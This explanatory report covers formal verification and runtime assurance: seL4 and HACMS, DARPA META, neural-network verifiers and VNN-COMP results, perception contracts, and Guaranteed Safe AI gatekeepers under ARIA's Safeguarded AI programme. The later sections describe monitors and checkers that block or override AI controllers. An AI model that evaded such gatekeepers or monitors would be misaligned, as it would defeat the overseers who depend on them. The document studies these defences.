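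They had also split the model into two views, one for the order of events and one for the data, and checked each with a different tool, but they never formally combined the results. Bakirtzis (2021), in *Compositional Cyber-Physical Systems Theory*, considers combining different kinds of models harder than combining models of the same kind. He writes that the latter is "largely solved", but relating requirements, behaviour and architecture to one another is not.

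Parts that learn from data meet their contracts only with some probability. If ten parts each meet their contracts 99% of the time, and nobody knows whether their failures are related, all ten can be guaranteed to meet them together only 90% of the time. With a hundred such parts, the same calculation gives a guarantee of 0%.

New requirements caused the most concern. If the aircraft also had to avoid unexpected obstacles, for example, it might have to stop partway along a trajectory, and the follower would have to tell the other parts. The simple "done" signals between layers would no longer be enough, and race conditions could arise among the new signals. Pinto and colleagues warn that engineers might have to rebuild the entire model. Contracts make it easy to replace a part behind a fixed interface, but they help much less when the interface has to change.

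### Enforcing the boundaries

Contracts cover only declared interactions. If two programs share a computer, one may overwrite the other's data, and no contract between them would cover this. DARPA's High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS) tried to make such interference impossible.

In 2013, according to Klein, Andronick and colleagues, in *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, professional attackers hired by DARPA broke into Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly itself. They could have crashed it or sent it anywhere they liked. The researchers then redesigned its software around seL4, the verified kernel described earlier. They explain the design using a small quadcopter with the same basic layout:

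- One computer flies the vehicle. Another communicates with the ground and runs the camera.
- On the second computer, the camera software and other old programs run inside a sealed-off copy of Linux. The designers assumed that attackers already controlled all of it.
- Commands can reach the flight computer only through one small component, which checks that they came from the ground station.

The argument for the whole vehicle then depends on that component and on seL4's proof that programs cannot change data without permission. The rest of the software on that computer can be faulty or hostile without affecting the flight. A running system has tens of thousands of objects and permissions, so the team generated them automatically from a diagram of the parts, and also generated proofs that they match the diagram. Boeing's engineers, who were not specialists in formal methods, did most of the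 work on the helicopter.

The attackers spent six weeks trying again on the new version and failed to break in, according to DARPA's *Revolutionizing Cyber Resiliency for Military Systems* (2025). DARPA then gave them control of the camera's section of the computer, and they could not break out of it. In February 2017 they attacked the helicopter during a flight with a safety pilot aboard, through the camera software and a virus from a USB stick. They compromised some subsystems, but the helicopter flew on safely. DARPA has since used the same tools on satellites and self-driving convoy trucks.

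This is the best evidence that verifying one part can protect a much larger system. But it supports a narrower conclusion than DARPA's claim that a proof of correct software "implies someone cannot hack it". Klein and colleagues acknowledge that they did not prove the system secure as a whole. They assumed the encryption was sound and did not try to prevent radio jamming. *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (2025) adds that the programme's autopilot checked that commands were authentic and correctly formed, which protects only against malformed messages.

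The kernel also cannot isolate parts that interact through the physical world, as Alice's parts did. Engineers have to find those interactions and write them into the contracts.

### META and the fivefold target

DARPA's META programme tried to extend composition from software to whole military vehicles. DARPA's programme page, *AVM*, lists among its objectives building a complex ground vehicle five times faster than usual and producing "certificates of correctness" for an entire vehicle. The effort of certification was meant to grow only in proportion to the vehicle's size, which would have avoided state explosion.

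META's certificates were probabilistic. According to Sztipanovits, Bapty and colleagues in *The META Toolchain* (2015), the software estimates the probability that a design meets each performance requirement, given the uncertainty in the models of its parts. One version included worn and damaged parts. Such a certificate helps engineers compare designs, but it is only as accurate as those models and, unlike a proof, does not cover every behaviour. META therefore also included conventional verification tools.

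The programme's researchers thought delays were partly due to the usual ways of dividing engineering work. Different specialists analyse a vehicle's mechanics, heat and electronics separately and tend to overlook how these affect one another. The resulting problems appear only in a prototype, which the team then has to redesign. META therefore developed a library of components, each with several kinds of model, and a language that describes only how the models interact. The language's formal definition ran to almost 20,000 lines, and writing it exposed inconsistencies in the tools.

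The resulting system, OpenMETA, had about 1.5 million lines of code and connected some 37 existing tools. Its main trial was a 2013 competition to design the drivetrain of an amphibious vehicle. More than 1,000 people in over 200 teams took part, and the software automatically scored 51,424 candidate designs in three months. A second trial in 2014 covered the hull.

These trials show that the tools worked and that many people could use them. They do not show a fivefold saving, which would require a comparison with similar vehicles designed in the ordinary way. Sztipanovits and colleagues say themselves that "significantly more data is needed" to measure the effect. They also list several unsolved problems:

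- The component library was too small to be useful more widely.
- Combining the most detailed models of every part was becoming too slow.
- The tools did not cover security or resilience.
- Product design and manufacturing were still separate steps.

The second problem suggests that META had not achieved effort in proportion to size, at least for detailed models.

### Why some divisions work

Contracts describe a division into parts but do not tell engineers where to divide. Matni, Ames and Doyle (2024), in *Toward a Theory of Control Architecture*, try to explain why robots, aircraft and even the human nervous system have similar layers. A slow top layer chooses goals, a middle layer plans a path, and a fast bottom layer follows it. They derive this arrangement from a single control problem:

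1. Start with the whole task: find a rule for the controls that completes the mission, obeys the laws of motion and stays within safe limits.
2. Give the planner its own copy of the vehicle's path, and require the planned and actual paths to be identical. This does not change the problem.
3. Replace that requirement with a penalty for any difference between the two. One layer can now choose the planned path while another keeps the vehicle close to it.

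The penalty shows what is lost by dividing the system into layers. The layers can work separately only if the difference between the planned path and the actual one stays small, so the planner must choose paths that the lower layer can follow. Alice's team planned the shape of the path separately from the speed along it, although the steering limit depended on both.

Layers are most useful when they have different strengths. In one of the paper's models, a mountain biker has to deal with unexpected bumps and with turns visible well in advance. For the simplest version, with bumps of size 1, the largest error from a bump is

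T + 1/(2ᴿ − 1)

where T is the delay before the rider responds and R is the number of bits in each command. Nerves can carry more detail only by being slower. Advance warning removes the delay term, so only precision matters for turns.

Suppose a reflex has a delay of 1 and sends one bit, while vision has a delay of 10 and sends ten bits. Suppose also that turns are ten times as large as bumps. Reflex alone gives a total error of 12, and vision alone gives about 10. If reflex handles the bumps and vision handles the turns, the total is about 2. In an experiment with a steering wheel and a simulated trail, people's error when they faced bumps and turns together was roughly the sum of their errors when they faced each alone, which suggests that researchers can analyse the two layers separately.

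The theory's derivation assumes a perfect model of the vehicle, and Matni and colleagues list uncertainty as an open problem. They call finding a general design method for such layers "arguably the most important open problem in engineering today".

### Sifakis's objections

Sifakis wrote in 2018 that, despite intensive research, nobody had found a practical way to deduce a whole system's properties automatically from those of its parts. He thinks computing may never have a theory as useful as the ones engineers use to design bridges or electrical circuits. In his view, researchers have preferred mathematically elegant theories that have little to do with real languages and systems.

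A more basic objection is that some requirements may not divide into requirements for parts. Sifakis cites a list of 28 abilities that California researchers proposed for driverless cars, such as following a police officer who is directing traffic. To verify that ability, engineers would need separate, precise requirements for recognising the officer, interpreting the gestures and controlling the car. He thought this looked insurmountable. Requirements that involve many vehicles may not divide either. When the power failed in San Francisco, each Waymo car's request for help was reasonable, but together the requests overwhelmed the queue. A contract could have limited the number of requests, but only if someone had realised that the limit mattered.

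HACMS partly answers the objection about cost. Its researchers deduced an important property of a large system from a few small parts, but they chose a property that, unlike good driving, depends mainly on keeping programs apart.

Sifakis had earlier recommended designing systems to be correct by construction, as an alternative to checking them once finished. *Compositionally Safe Construction of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Bozga and Sifakis, 2024) applies this approach to autopilots, using assumptions and guarantees. It treats driving as a small number of standard situations, each with an area of free road around the car. An autopilot that handles each situation safely can also safely handle a journey made up of them. Sifakis therefore objects to verifying arbitrary large systems after engineers have built them, but not to reasoning about parts.

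The method relies on simple formulas for how a car accelerates and brakes. In the 2025 study that Sifakis co-wrote, seven of eight open autopilots did not brake consistently, so their builders would have to redesign them before such a proof could apply.

*Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) finds the clearest successes in closed factories and warehouses, and predicts that formal methods will give strong guarantees for selected components. Contracts help explain why. One part of a system can guarantee what another assumes, but no part can guarantee assumptions about the outside world. A warehouse owner can make such an assumption true by keeping people out of the robots' aisles, but nobody has that much control over a public road. According to Wongpiromsarn and colleagues, the greatest barrier to certification is ensuring that assumptions from earlier stages of design agree with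 the formal model.

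## What can be proved about neural networks and the AI systems built from them?

Engineers can prove that a neural network's output stays within set limits for every input in a given range, if the network is fairly small. They can rarely prove that the output is correct, because nobody can precisely define correctness for inputs such as photographs or sentences. Some proposals for guaranteeing the safety of whole AI systems therefore check the network's proposed actions against a model of the world instead of verifying the network itself.

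### No readable design and often no specification

A neural network is a long calculation made of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by fixed numbers, adds up the results and applies a simple function to the total. The most common function is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z), which equals z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. The fixed numbers are the network's *parameters*, and training adjusts them until the outputs fit a set of examples.

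The team that verified the seL4 kernel could find the invariants for its proof because people had designed the kernel and knew why each part was there. Nobody chooses a network's parameters one by one, so nobody can explain them in this way. The *Transformer Circuits Thread*, Anthropic's index of its research into how its models work, said in late 2025 that nobody really knows how large language models work internally. Nanda (2025) reported in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that a Google DeepMind team working on the same problem had stopped pursuing a complete understanding of models in favor of work that serves concrete safety goals and that researchers can test on today's models.

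Researchers can sometimes extract a full explanation from a very small network. *Provably Safe AI*, a recorded talk, describes a network that had learned to add numbers. An automated process extracted the network's method as Python code, and the researchers proved in the verification language Dafny that this code adds any numbers correctly. The proof covers only the code, so engineers would have to run the code instead of the network, or prove that the two always give the same output.

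The other difficulty is the specification. A driverless car should recognise pedestrians, but a camera image is a list of perhaps millions of numbers, and nobody can write down which lists show a pedestrian. If they could, they would not need to train a network. Researchers usually verify a substitute called *local robustness*. They take one image x that the network classifies correctly, and try to prove that small changes do not alter the answer:

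for every image x′ with |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε at every position i, class(x′) = class(x)

With ε = 1/255, each colour value can move up or down by 1 on the usual scale of 0 to 255. A tiny colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 such values, so the proof covers up to 3³⁰⁷², or about 10¹⁴⁶⁵, images, which is more than any test could check. But all of these images look the same to a person, and the proof does not cover the same pedestrian seen from one step to the left.

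### A network with two units

Suppose an engineer wants to prove that the network y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) never outputs more than 1 when x is between −1 and 1.

The simplest method tracks ranges, as abstract interpretation does for ordinary programs. Each unit's output lies between 0 and 1, so y is at most 2. This bound is correct but too loose, because the two units never reach 1 together.

Splitting the range at x = 0 solves the problem. If x is zero or more, the second unit outputs 0 and y = x, which is at most 1. If x is zero or less, the first unit outputs 0 and y = −x, which is also at most 1.

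Better bounds can avoid the split. Over this range, ReLU(x) never rises above the straight line (x + 1)/2, and ReLU(−x) never rises above (1 − x)/2. The two lines add up to 1, so y ≤ 1. The lines work where the ranges failed because both depend on x, so an increase in one cancels a decrease in the other. At x = 0, the lines still allow y to be as high as 1, although it is actually 0. In a network with many layers, such errors accumulate.

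### Bounding and splitting

Modern verifiers combine these methods:

1. *Search for a counterexample.* The tool starts from an allowed input and changes it step by step to bring the output closer to a violation. If it finds one, the property is false.
2. *Propagate bounds.* It calculates ranges or lines for the first layer, uses them to bound the next, and continues to the output. If the final bounds satisfy the specification, the property is proved.
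3. *Branch.* Otherwise it picks an *undecided* unit, one whose total could be positive or negative, and treats the two possibilities as separate cases. In each case the unit is now exactly linear.
4. *Bound again.* It repeats the second step for each case, discards the cases it has proved, and splits the rest.

With k undecided units there are up to 2ᵏ cases, another form of state explosion. In practice the bounds often settle a case long before the tool has split every unit. Zhou, Chavez and colleagues speed this up further in *Clip-and-Verify* by cutting away parts of the input range that cannot contain a violation. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that this can more than halve the running time on some control problems.

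No such improvement is likely to work quickly on every network, because the problem is as hard as satisfiability (SAT). A programmer can turn any 3-SAT formula into a network with one input per variable, each between 0 and 1:

- For a condition such as "a, or b, or not c", the programmer adds the unit ReLU(c − a − b). If the inputs are all 0 or 1, it outputs 1 when the condition fails and 0 when it holds.
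- For each variable x, the programmer adds ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1). This is 0 when x is 0 or 1, and positive anywhere in between.

The formula has a solution exactly when some input makes all of these outputs zero, so a verifier that could always determine quickly whether such an input exists could solve 3-SAT quickly. The verification problem is also in NP, because once the on and off units are specified, the rest is linear and quick to check. Verifying ReLU networks is therefore *NP-complete*, and no method can do it quickly for every network unless P equals NP.

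### Reluplex and collision avoidance

Guy Katz and colleagues proved this result in 2017 in the paper that introduced Reluplex, a verifier based on the simplex method for solving linear inequalities. Reluplex lets a unit temporarily break the ReLU rule, then tries to repair the violation, and splits into cases only if repeated repairs fail. It could handle networks about ten times larger than earlier methods.

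Its main test was ACAS Xu, a version of the ACAS X collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Engineers had trained 45 small networks to replace a table of advice larger than two gigabytes. Each network has 300 ReLU units. It has only five inputs, which describe the positions and speeds of two aircraft, so people could write exact specifications. One specification was that a network must never output "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching.

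Some of these checks originally took days, and others never finished. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the annual contest for verifiers now allows 116 seconds for each check. However, a network could satisfy all ten properties and still give bad advice in situations that none of them covers. A proof about one piece of advice also does not show that the aircraft will avoid each other over time.

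### What verifiers could do in 2026

The 2026 competition had 3,373 problems in its main track. These are some of the networks:

| Task | Parameters | Input values | Property to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting sentences sent to a chatbot | 4,000 | 30 | Rewording does not change the category |
| Collision advice (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | The advice suits the situation |
| Classifying tiny photographs with a transformer | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | Shifts of one colour step do not change the answer |
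| Classifying ordinary photographs (VGG-16) | 138 million | 150,528 | Altering one or more pixels does not change the answer |

The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the problems, or 94%. It proved the property in 1,982 cases and found a counterexample in 1,182. The runner-up, Vibecheck, settled 3,108. Two researchers built it in two months with the AI programming tool Claude Code.

The 94% may not hold for the networks an engineer wants to verify, because participants voted on what to include in the main track and some researchers had simplified their networks to make them easier to verify. The competition's version of YOLO, a system that finds objects in images, has a much smaller core than the original and takes images of 52 by 52 pixels. Scores are also hard to compare from year to year because the problems change. The largest network had 138 million parameters in both 2025 and 2026,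 but in 2026 at least half of the participants voted to include it in the main track.

Splitting into cases helps verifiers prove more properties. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry that only searches for counterexamples and propagates bounds, proved 544 properties, fewer than the winner, which also splits into cases. The two ran on different hardware, so splitting doesn't account for all of the difference. But SuperSimple found 1,007 counterexamples, almost as many as the winner, which suggests that showing a network is unsafe is often easier than proving it safe.

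Verifiers also make mistakes. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. Agate, an unfinished newcomer, gave 955 such answers, partly because of a late bug. Other errors come from rounding, because many verifiers reason about exact numbers while a computer runs the network with rounded ones. In 2025, Kaulen and colleagues found that an input could break a property on one type of hardware but not on another. When they allowed an error of one millionth in checking counterexamples, one tool's count of wrong answers rose from 2 to 20. The organisers hope eventually to require tools to produce proofs that a separate program can check, which would shrink the trusted base.

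### The price of a network that can be verified

Engineers can train a network to be easier to verify, but this usually makes it less accurate. Ladner and colleagues give results for networks trained this way on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny photographs in ten categories. With changes of up to two colour steps, one network classified 83.5% of test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN proved robustness for 66.0%. With changes of up to eight steps, which a person would hardly notice, the figures fell to 57.2% and 35.5%. Networks trained only for accuracy classify more than 95% of these images correctly.

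A more accurate network can also have a weaker guarantee. When researchers widened the first network, its accuracy rose to 85.4%, but the share of images proved robust fell to 60.3%. For another 14.3%, the verifier had not finished after 1,000 seconds. If all those checks had succeeded, the wider network's proved share would have been 74.6%, while the narrower one's could have been at most 72.6%. The wider network may therefore be more robust, but the unfinished checks leave this unknown.

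### The distance to language models

Companies rarely publish the sizes of their leading models, but Moonshot's Kimi K2, an open model from 2025, has about a trillion parameters, roughly 7,000 times as many as VGG-16. Language models are transformers, which are harder to bound than simple ReLU networks, and Kimi K2 is about 13 million times the size of the transformers in the table. Researchers have begun to develop bounds for GPT-style models, but they are still far from bounding a model as large as Kimi K2.

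Specifying what to prove about a network may turn out to be a bigger problem than the network's size. The competition's sentence-sorting task shows this difficulty for language. Its networks recognise, for example, when a user is asking a chatbot whether it is human. A language model first converts each sentence into a list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in space, and a small network then classifies that point. The researchers reworded each sentence in several ways, drew the smallest box around the resulting points, and asked for a proof that the small network gives the same answer everywhere in the box.

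The proof does not cover the language model that produces the numbers. A new wording might fall outside the box, and parts of the box may not correspond to any sentence. Even if a computer could verify the whole language model, someone would still have to define every way of asking the question, and it would be much harder to define every answer that could help someone build a weapon.

### Perception contracts

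Engineers can avoid defining "pedestrian" if they only need to know how far away the nearest obstacle is. A *perception contract* sets a limit on the error in a network's estimate of a quantity such as this distance. Engineers prove that the vehicle is safe if the error stays within the limit, and then measure how often it does. Sayan Mitra, who had helped analyse Alice's failure, developed this approach with Angello Astorga, Chiao Hsieh and P. Madhusudan in *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems* (2023).

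In the braking car example from the section on hybrid systems, the software may choose Drive at 20 metres per second only if the obstacle is at least 42.8 metres away. Suppose the distance comes from a camera and a neural network, and the contract requires that the estimate never exceed the true distance by more than 10%. The software can then choose Drive only when the estimate is at least 1.1 × 42.8, or 47.1 metres. Whenever it does, the true distance is at least 42.8 metres, so the earlier proof still applies and the engineer doesn't have to look inside the network. The engineer can also work backwards from a braking threshold. If the car brakes whenever the estimate drops below 50 metres, it can tolerate estimates up to about 17% too high.

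The proof is certain within its model, but the evidence that the network meets its contract is statistical. Suppose engineers test the network on 30,000 images chosen at random from the conditions in which the car will drive, and every estimate is within the limit. They can then be 95% confident, by the formula in the testing section, that fewer than one image in 10,000 breaks the contract. If the camera takes ten images a second, a rate of one in 10,000 would mean a violation about every 17 minutes.

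One bad estimate need not cause a crash, because it delays braking by only a tenth of a second, and requiring another 3 metres of room would cover that. But errors tend to occur in succession. A network that misjudges a person in dark clothing at night will probably do so in every image until the car is very close, so engineers cannot treat the errors as independent. The measured error rate also applies only to conditions like those in the test. Engineers can therefore prove that the car will not hit an obstacle if the contract holds, and can estimate how often it holds on familiar roads.

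Another approach replaces the camera with a second network. Ladner and colleagues describe a controller that steers a taxiing aircraft using camera images. Researchers trained a generator to produce runway images from four numbers: the aircraft's distance from the centreline, its heading, and two values for changes in the surroundings. Joining the generator to the controller makes a single network with four inputs, which is small enough to verify over whole ranges of positions. The proof covers every image the generator can produce, but the real camera may produce others, and nobody has proved that the generator is a sound model of it.

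### Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, want developers of powerful AI to meet standards at least as strict as those for other safety-critical systems, and to bear the burden of showing that they do. The framework has three components, each with weaker and stronger versions:

- *World model.* This describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings. At the weak end there is no explicit model, or only a trained simulator that nobody can inspect. Experts can audit a stronger one line by line. The strongest would come with a proof that it is a sound abstraction of the laws of physics.
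- *Safety specification.* This states which effects are acceptable. A weak version relies on human ratings or on a network trained to imitate them. A stronger one defines particular harms exactly. The most ambitious would cover everything people care about, which nobody knows how to write.
- *Verifier.* This provides evidence that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The evidence can range from a few tests, through statistical estimates, to a proof that a small program can check.

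The components depend on one another. A perfect proof based on a simulator that nobody can inspect shows only that the AI system is safe in the simulator.

The guarantee can be a probability. Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, the plan of a British research programme, suggests limiting how much more likely harm becomes than if the AI system did nothing:

P(harm | action) − P(harm | no action) ≤ δ

Experts may disagree on these probabilities, so the plan also allows for cases in which nobody knows them. For example, if experts think an action would add between a 1 in 10,000 and a 1 in 1,000 chance of overloading a power line, a cautious verifier uses 1 in 1,000.

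In a *gatekeeper* design under this framework, the AI system proposes an action with a proof that the action is safe, and a simple checker blocks any action without a valid proof. Nobody needs to understand the network, because the checker examines only the action and its proof.

### Safeguarded AI in 2026

The main attempt to put these ideas into practice is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that Dalrymple started at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) in 2024. The programme originally aimed to use advanced AI with mathematical guarantees in areas such as energy and medicine, and so persuade governments that powerful AI should operate only behind gatekeepers. Nine teams received funding to work on applications, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025).

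The programme has since changed direction twice. In November 2025 ARIA cancelled a plan to train specialised AI models for the work and moved the £18 million to software tools. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general-purpose models were improving faster than expected and would probably learn the necessary skills anyway. ARIA then dropped a planned second round of funding for physical applications such as energy and focused on cybersecurity. Ammann, who took over as director, wrote in May 2026 that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely.

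ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* web page lists eight new projects that share £22 million. They will test whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware are secure, including code on Android phones and systems for containing AI agents. ARIA accepts further proposals throughout the year, and the programme ends in 2027.

Most of this work would verify what AI systems produce rather than how they behave. That goal is more modest, and verified software such as seL4 already provides a precedent for it. ARIA made the changes in response to the speed of AI progress and the state of politics, so they are not evidence that guaranteed safe AI is impossible. But the programme will now provide less evidence about whether world models work for physical systems.

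### Can anyone write the world model?

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that nobody can build the world models that such guarantees need. Physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of symbolic rules that a computer could use to derive what will happen. Even with such rules, a prover would need accurate data about the starting conditions, and that data is very hard to obtain. Engineers have known about these limits for decades, and Dickson finds it puzzling that leading advocates of formal verification have mostly dismissed them.

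Biology is the clearest example. Proving that a new DNA sequence is harmless would require a model of what it could do in any living thing it reached. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, another recorded talk, compares this to asking for "a thousand years of progress in microbiology", and notes that scientists do not know what much of human RNA does. The evidence firmly supports the critics here. AI could speed up biology, but a proof would still depend on facts established by experiment.

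One reply is that a safety proof needs a cautious model, not an accurate one. The braking proof assumes that a car always slows by at least a certain amount, so it doesn't have to predict exactly how the car will slow down. This answers Dickson's point about exact rules and starting conditions wherever engineers can find limits that reality stays within. It does not help much with DNA, because a cautious checker would have to reject every sequence whose effects are unknown, including most of those a researcher might want to make. Engineers can measure how much useful activity a cautious model permits in each application, and how often real observations fall outside the model.

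Advocates can also choose areas where good models are possible. One of ARIA's teams interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes they described. A supply chain is far simpler than a cell, and its managers already record most of the quantities that matter. Computer security is even easier to model, since much of a program's environment is other software. Success in such areas would support the method, but it would not show that anyone can model how a general-purpose chatbot might affect its users or how they might use its answers.

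In a comment on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro accepted most of Dickson's specific points and agreed that the rarity of formal methods is some evidence of serious obstacles. But he reached a different conclusion because he expected attackers to become much more powerful and AI systems to become much better at mathematics. Events since 2024 have supported both predictions. AI systems that are good at mathematics can do much of the work of finding proofs, but Dickson's main objection is about the premises of those proofs, and a better prover can't supply missing facts about cells or people.

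Gatekeepers reduce the problem by blocking any action that the model does not cover, but they work only if people use them. *Formal Verification is Overrated* favours using AI to write verified software, but argues that restricting AI to this would be uncompetitive, since a developer without the restriction could offer much more. *Provably Safe AI* proposes to solve this by outlawing general AI without quantitative safety bounds, just as it is illegal to sell a drug without them. Drug companies get their figures from clinical trials, not from a model of the body, so the comparison gives less support to formal proof than it seems to. It does support requiring numerical evidence of safety, which testing could also provide for common harms.

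Whether companies would accept gatekeepers depends on politics as much as on mathematics. ARIA had hoped that developers might not openly release dangerous, general-purpose AI, but now considers that hope refuted.

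## What protects a system that cannot be fully verified?

Engineers can protect a system they cannot fully verify by adding a small safeguard that they can verify. The safeguard monitors the system while it runs and overrides it before it breaks a limit. This approach, called *runtime assurance*, resembles the gatekeepers in the previous section, but engineers have used it for decades. The US Air Force credits one version with saving at least 12 pilots.

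### The Simplex architecture

Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, set out the best-known design in a 2001 article, "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the idea with a program that sorts lists. Suppose engineers have a fast sorting program that is too complex to verify and a slow one that they have proved correct. They can use the fast one safely like this:

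1. A small verified component lets the fast program rearrange the list, but not add, delete or change any item.
2. When the fast program finishes, the component goes through the list once to check that it is in order.
3. If the list is out of order, or the fast program takes too long, the slow program sorts it instead.

The result is always correct, even if the fast program is full of bugs.

A vehicle's controller is harder to check, because there may be no quick way to tell whether a steering command is correct. Sha's solution checks only whether the vehicle could still recover after carrying out the command. His *Simplex architecture* (unrelated to the simplex method for linear inequalities) combines a capable but unverified controller, a simple verified one, and a monitor that switches between them.

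The Boeing 777 has a similar arrangement. Its normal controller ran new and complex flight control software, while its secondary controller used control laws that had been in service on the Boeing 747 for more than 25 years. The normal controller is supposed to keep the aircraft within the range of conditions the secondary one can handle.

Simplex differs from the older approach of having separate teams write several versions of a program. Foo's lecture slides, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, summarise Sha's argument that splitting a budget between versions can make a system more or less reliable, depending on its design. In Sha's view, a simple and reliable core matters more than how much the versions differ.

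### The switching rule

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes being safe from not yet having broken a limit. A car two feet from a wall and heading toward it at 100 miles per hour has not hit it yet, but can no longer avoid it. The *safe set* S contains only states from which the simple controller can keep the system within its limits indefinitely.

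If F(x, u) is the state that follows when the system is in state x and carries out command u, the rule is:

use the capable controller's command u if F(x, u) is in S; otherwise use the simple controller's command.

Take the braking car from earlier sections, travelling at 20 metres per second with an obstacle 42.5 metres ahead. The simple controller brakes at 5 metres per second squared, so the car is in the safe set if v² ≤ 10d. The monitor checks a new command every tenth of a second:

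- *Hold the speed.* The car would be 40.5 metres from the obstacle and need 40 metres to stop. The monitor allows the command.
- *Accelerate at 2 metres per second squared.* The car would be 40.49 metres away and need 40.8 metres to stop. The monitor rejects the command and the simple controller brakes.

The rule in the section on hybrid systems would have required braking in both cases, because it assumed the strongest possible acceleration. Checking the actual command instead lets the car hold its speed until the obstacle is 42 metres away.

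The safety proof is short. The car starts in the safe set. If the monitor allows a command, the next state is also in the set, because the monitor has checked that. If the monitor rejects the command, the car is still in the set, and the simple controller takes over and keeps it there. The capable controller could be a neural network or a person, and engineers can replace it without repeating the proof.

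They do have to verify the monitor, the switch and the simple controller. Sha adds that faults in the capable controller must not be able to corrupt these parts, and that they must always run on time. An isolating kernel such as seL4 can help with the first requirement. The prediction F also has to be accurate, or at least conservative. If the car can brake at only 4 metres per second squared on a wet road, a safe set calculated for 5 is too large.

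Calculating the safe set is often the hardest step. In *A Simplex Architecture for Hybrid Systems using Barrier Certificates*, Yang, Islam and colleagues derive it from mathematical proofs of safety similar to invariants. Another method avoids calculating the whole set. At each step, the monitor simulates the path the system would take if the simple fallback controller took over after the proposed command. It allows the command only if the path stays within the system's limits and ends in a state known to be safe, such as a standstill. Here, even the fallback controller can be unverified, because the monitor checks each path before relying on it. If the controller fails to find a new path, the system follows the last one that passed.

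### Smaller corrections and learned controllers

Switching between controllers can be abrupt. If the capable controller in the example kept commanding acceleration, the car would brake hard for half a second, accelerate for a tenth of a second, then brake to a stop. Engineers can prevent this by keeping the simple controller in control until the system meets a separate condition for switching back.

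A *control barrier function* instead changes each command by the smallest amount needed. It is a quantity h that is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge. For the car, h = 2bd − v². The filter chooses the command closest to the one requested that satisfies

h′ + kh ≥ 0

where h′ is the rate of change of h and k is a positive number that the engineer chooses. The closer h is to zero, the more slowly it may fall, so it never becomes negative. For the car, h′ = −2v(a + b), so the acceleration a can be at most kh/(2v) − b. With k = 1 per second and a speed of 20 metres per second, the limits are:

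| Distance to obstacle (m) | Highest acceleration allowed (m/s²) |
|---|---|
| 68 | 2 (full acceleration) |
| 60 | 0 |
| 50 | −2.5 |
| 40 | −5 (full braking) |

This gives a smoother ride, but the filter starts to restrict the car at 68 metres, whereas Simplex would still allow full acceleration at 43. A larger k delays the correction and makes it sharper. The engineer also has to find an h for which an acceptable command always exists, which is difficult for complicated machines.

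The Robotarium is a laboratory that lets people run their own programs on a group of small robots over the internet. Its staff cannot verify every program that strangers submit, so a filter changes any command that would make robots collide.

Filters are also useful for *reinforcement learning*, in which a controller learns by trying actions and receiving rewards. Penalties discourage dangerous actions but do not rule them out. A *shield* is a filter that blocks them during and after training. In the earlier example of a car on a row of squares, the computer worked out every state from which the car could always avoid a crash. A shield could let a learning program make any move that keeps the car within those states. Hobbs and colleagues note that researchers are still working out how best to include shields in training.

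### The record in aviation

In May 2016 a student pilot flying an F-16 over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft dived from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while the instructor shouted over the radio to recover. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) then rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

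Auto GCAS is a Simplex design with a human as the capable controller. It continually predicts the path of a single recovery manoeuvre and compares it with a map of the terrain. If the path comes within a safety margin of the ground, the system takes over.

The US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) developed the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) with Lockheed Martin and NASA. AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014, while Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* gives the figures as 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. Neither source dates its count, so one may be older. *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024) reports that flying a controllable aircraft into the ground causes 75% of F-16 pilot deaths. AFRL estimates that the system can prevent 98% of these crashes.

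The rescues are strong evidence that a simple fallback can save a system whose main controller fails completely. They do not give a success rate, because they do not include any crashes the fallback failed to prevent. The task also suits the method unusually well, since the ground does not move and one manoeuvre is nearly always the right response.

ASTM International published a standard for this kind of design, F3269, in 2017. It describes how to limit the behaviour of unmanned aircraft whose software is too complex to certify in the usual way, and a 2021 revision allows filters as well as switches. The standard includes designs with several fallback controllers, for instance one each for avoiding the ground, other aircraft and no-fly zones.

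These controllers can conflict. One experimental system deals with the most urgent danger first, so it might enter a no-fly zone to avoid hitting the ground. A single controller that accounts for all the dangers together can find better manoeuvres, but it costs more and takes longer to develop.

### Repair agents and rational agents

Designers have to choose a fallback before they know what will go wrong. Wolf Kohn, one of the founders of hybrid systems theory, wanted software to design the response when needed. In his interview with Muehlhauser, he described safety agents that estimate how likely a system is to leave its acceptable range soon. If the risk is high, another agent designs a new controller to prevent the failure. Kohn reported "considerable success" with a prototype that managed a small electricity grid, but gave no figures.

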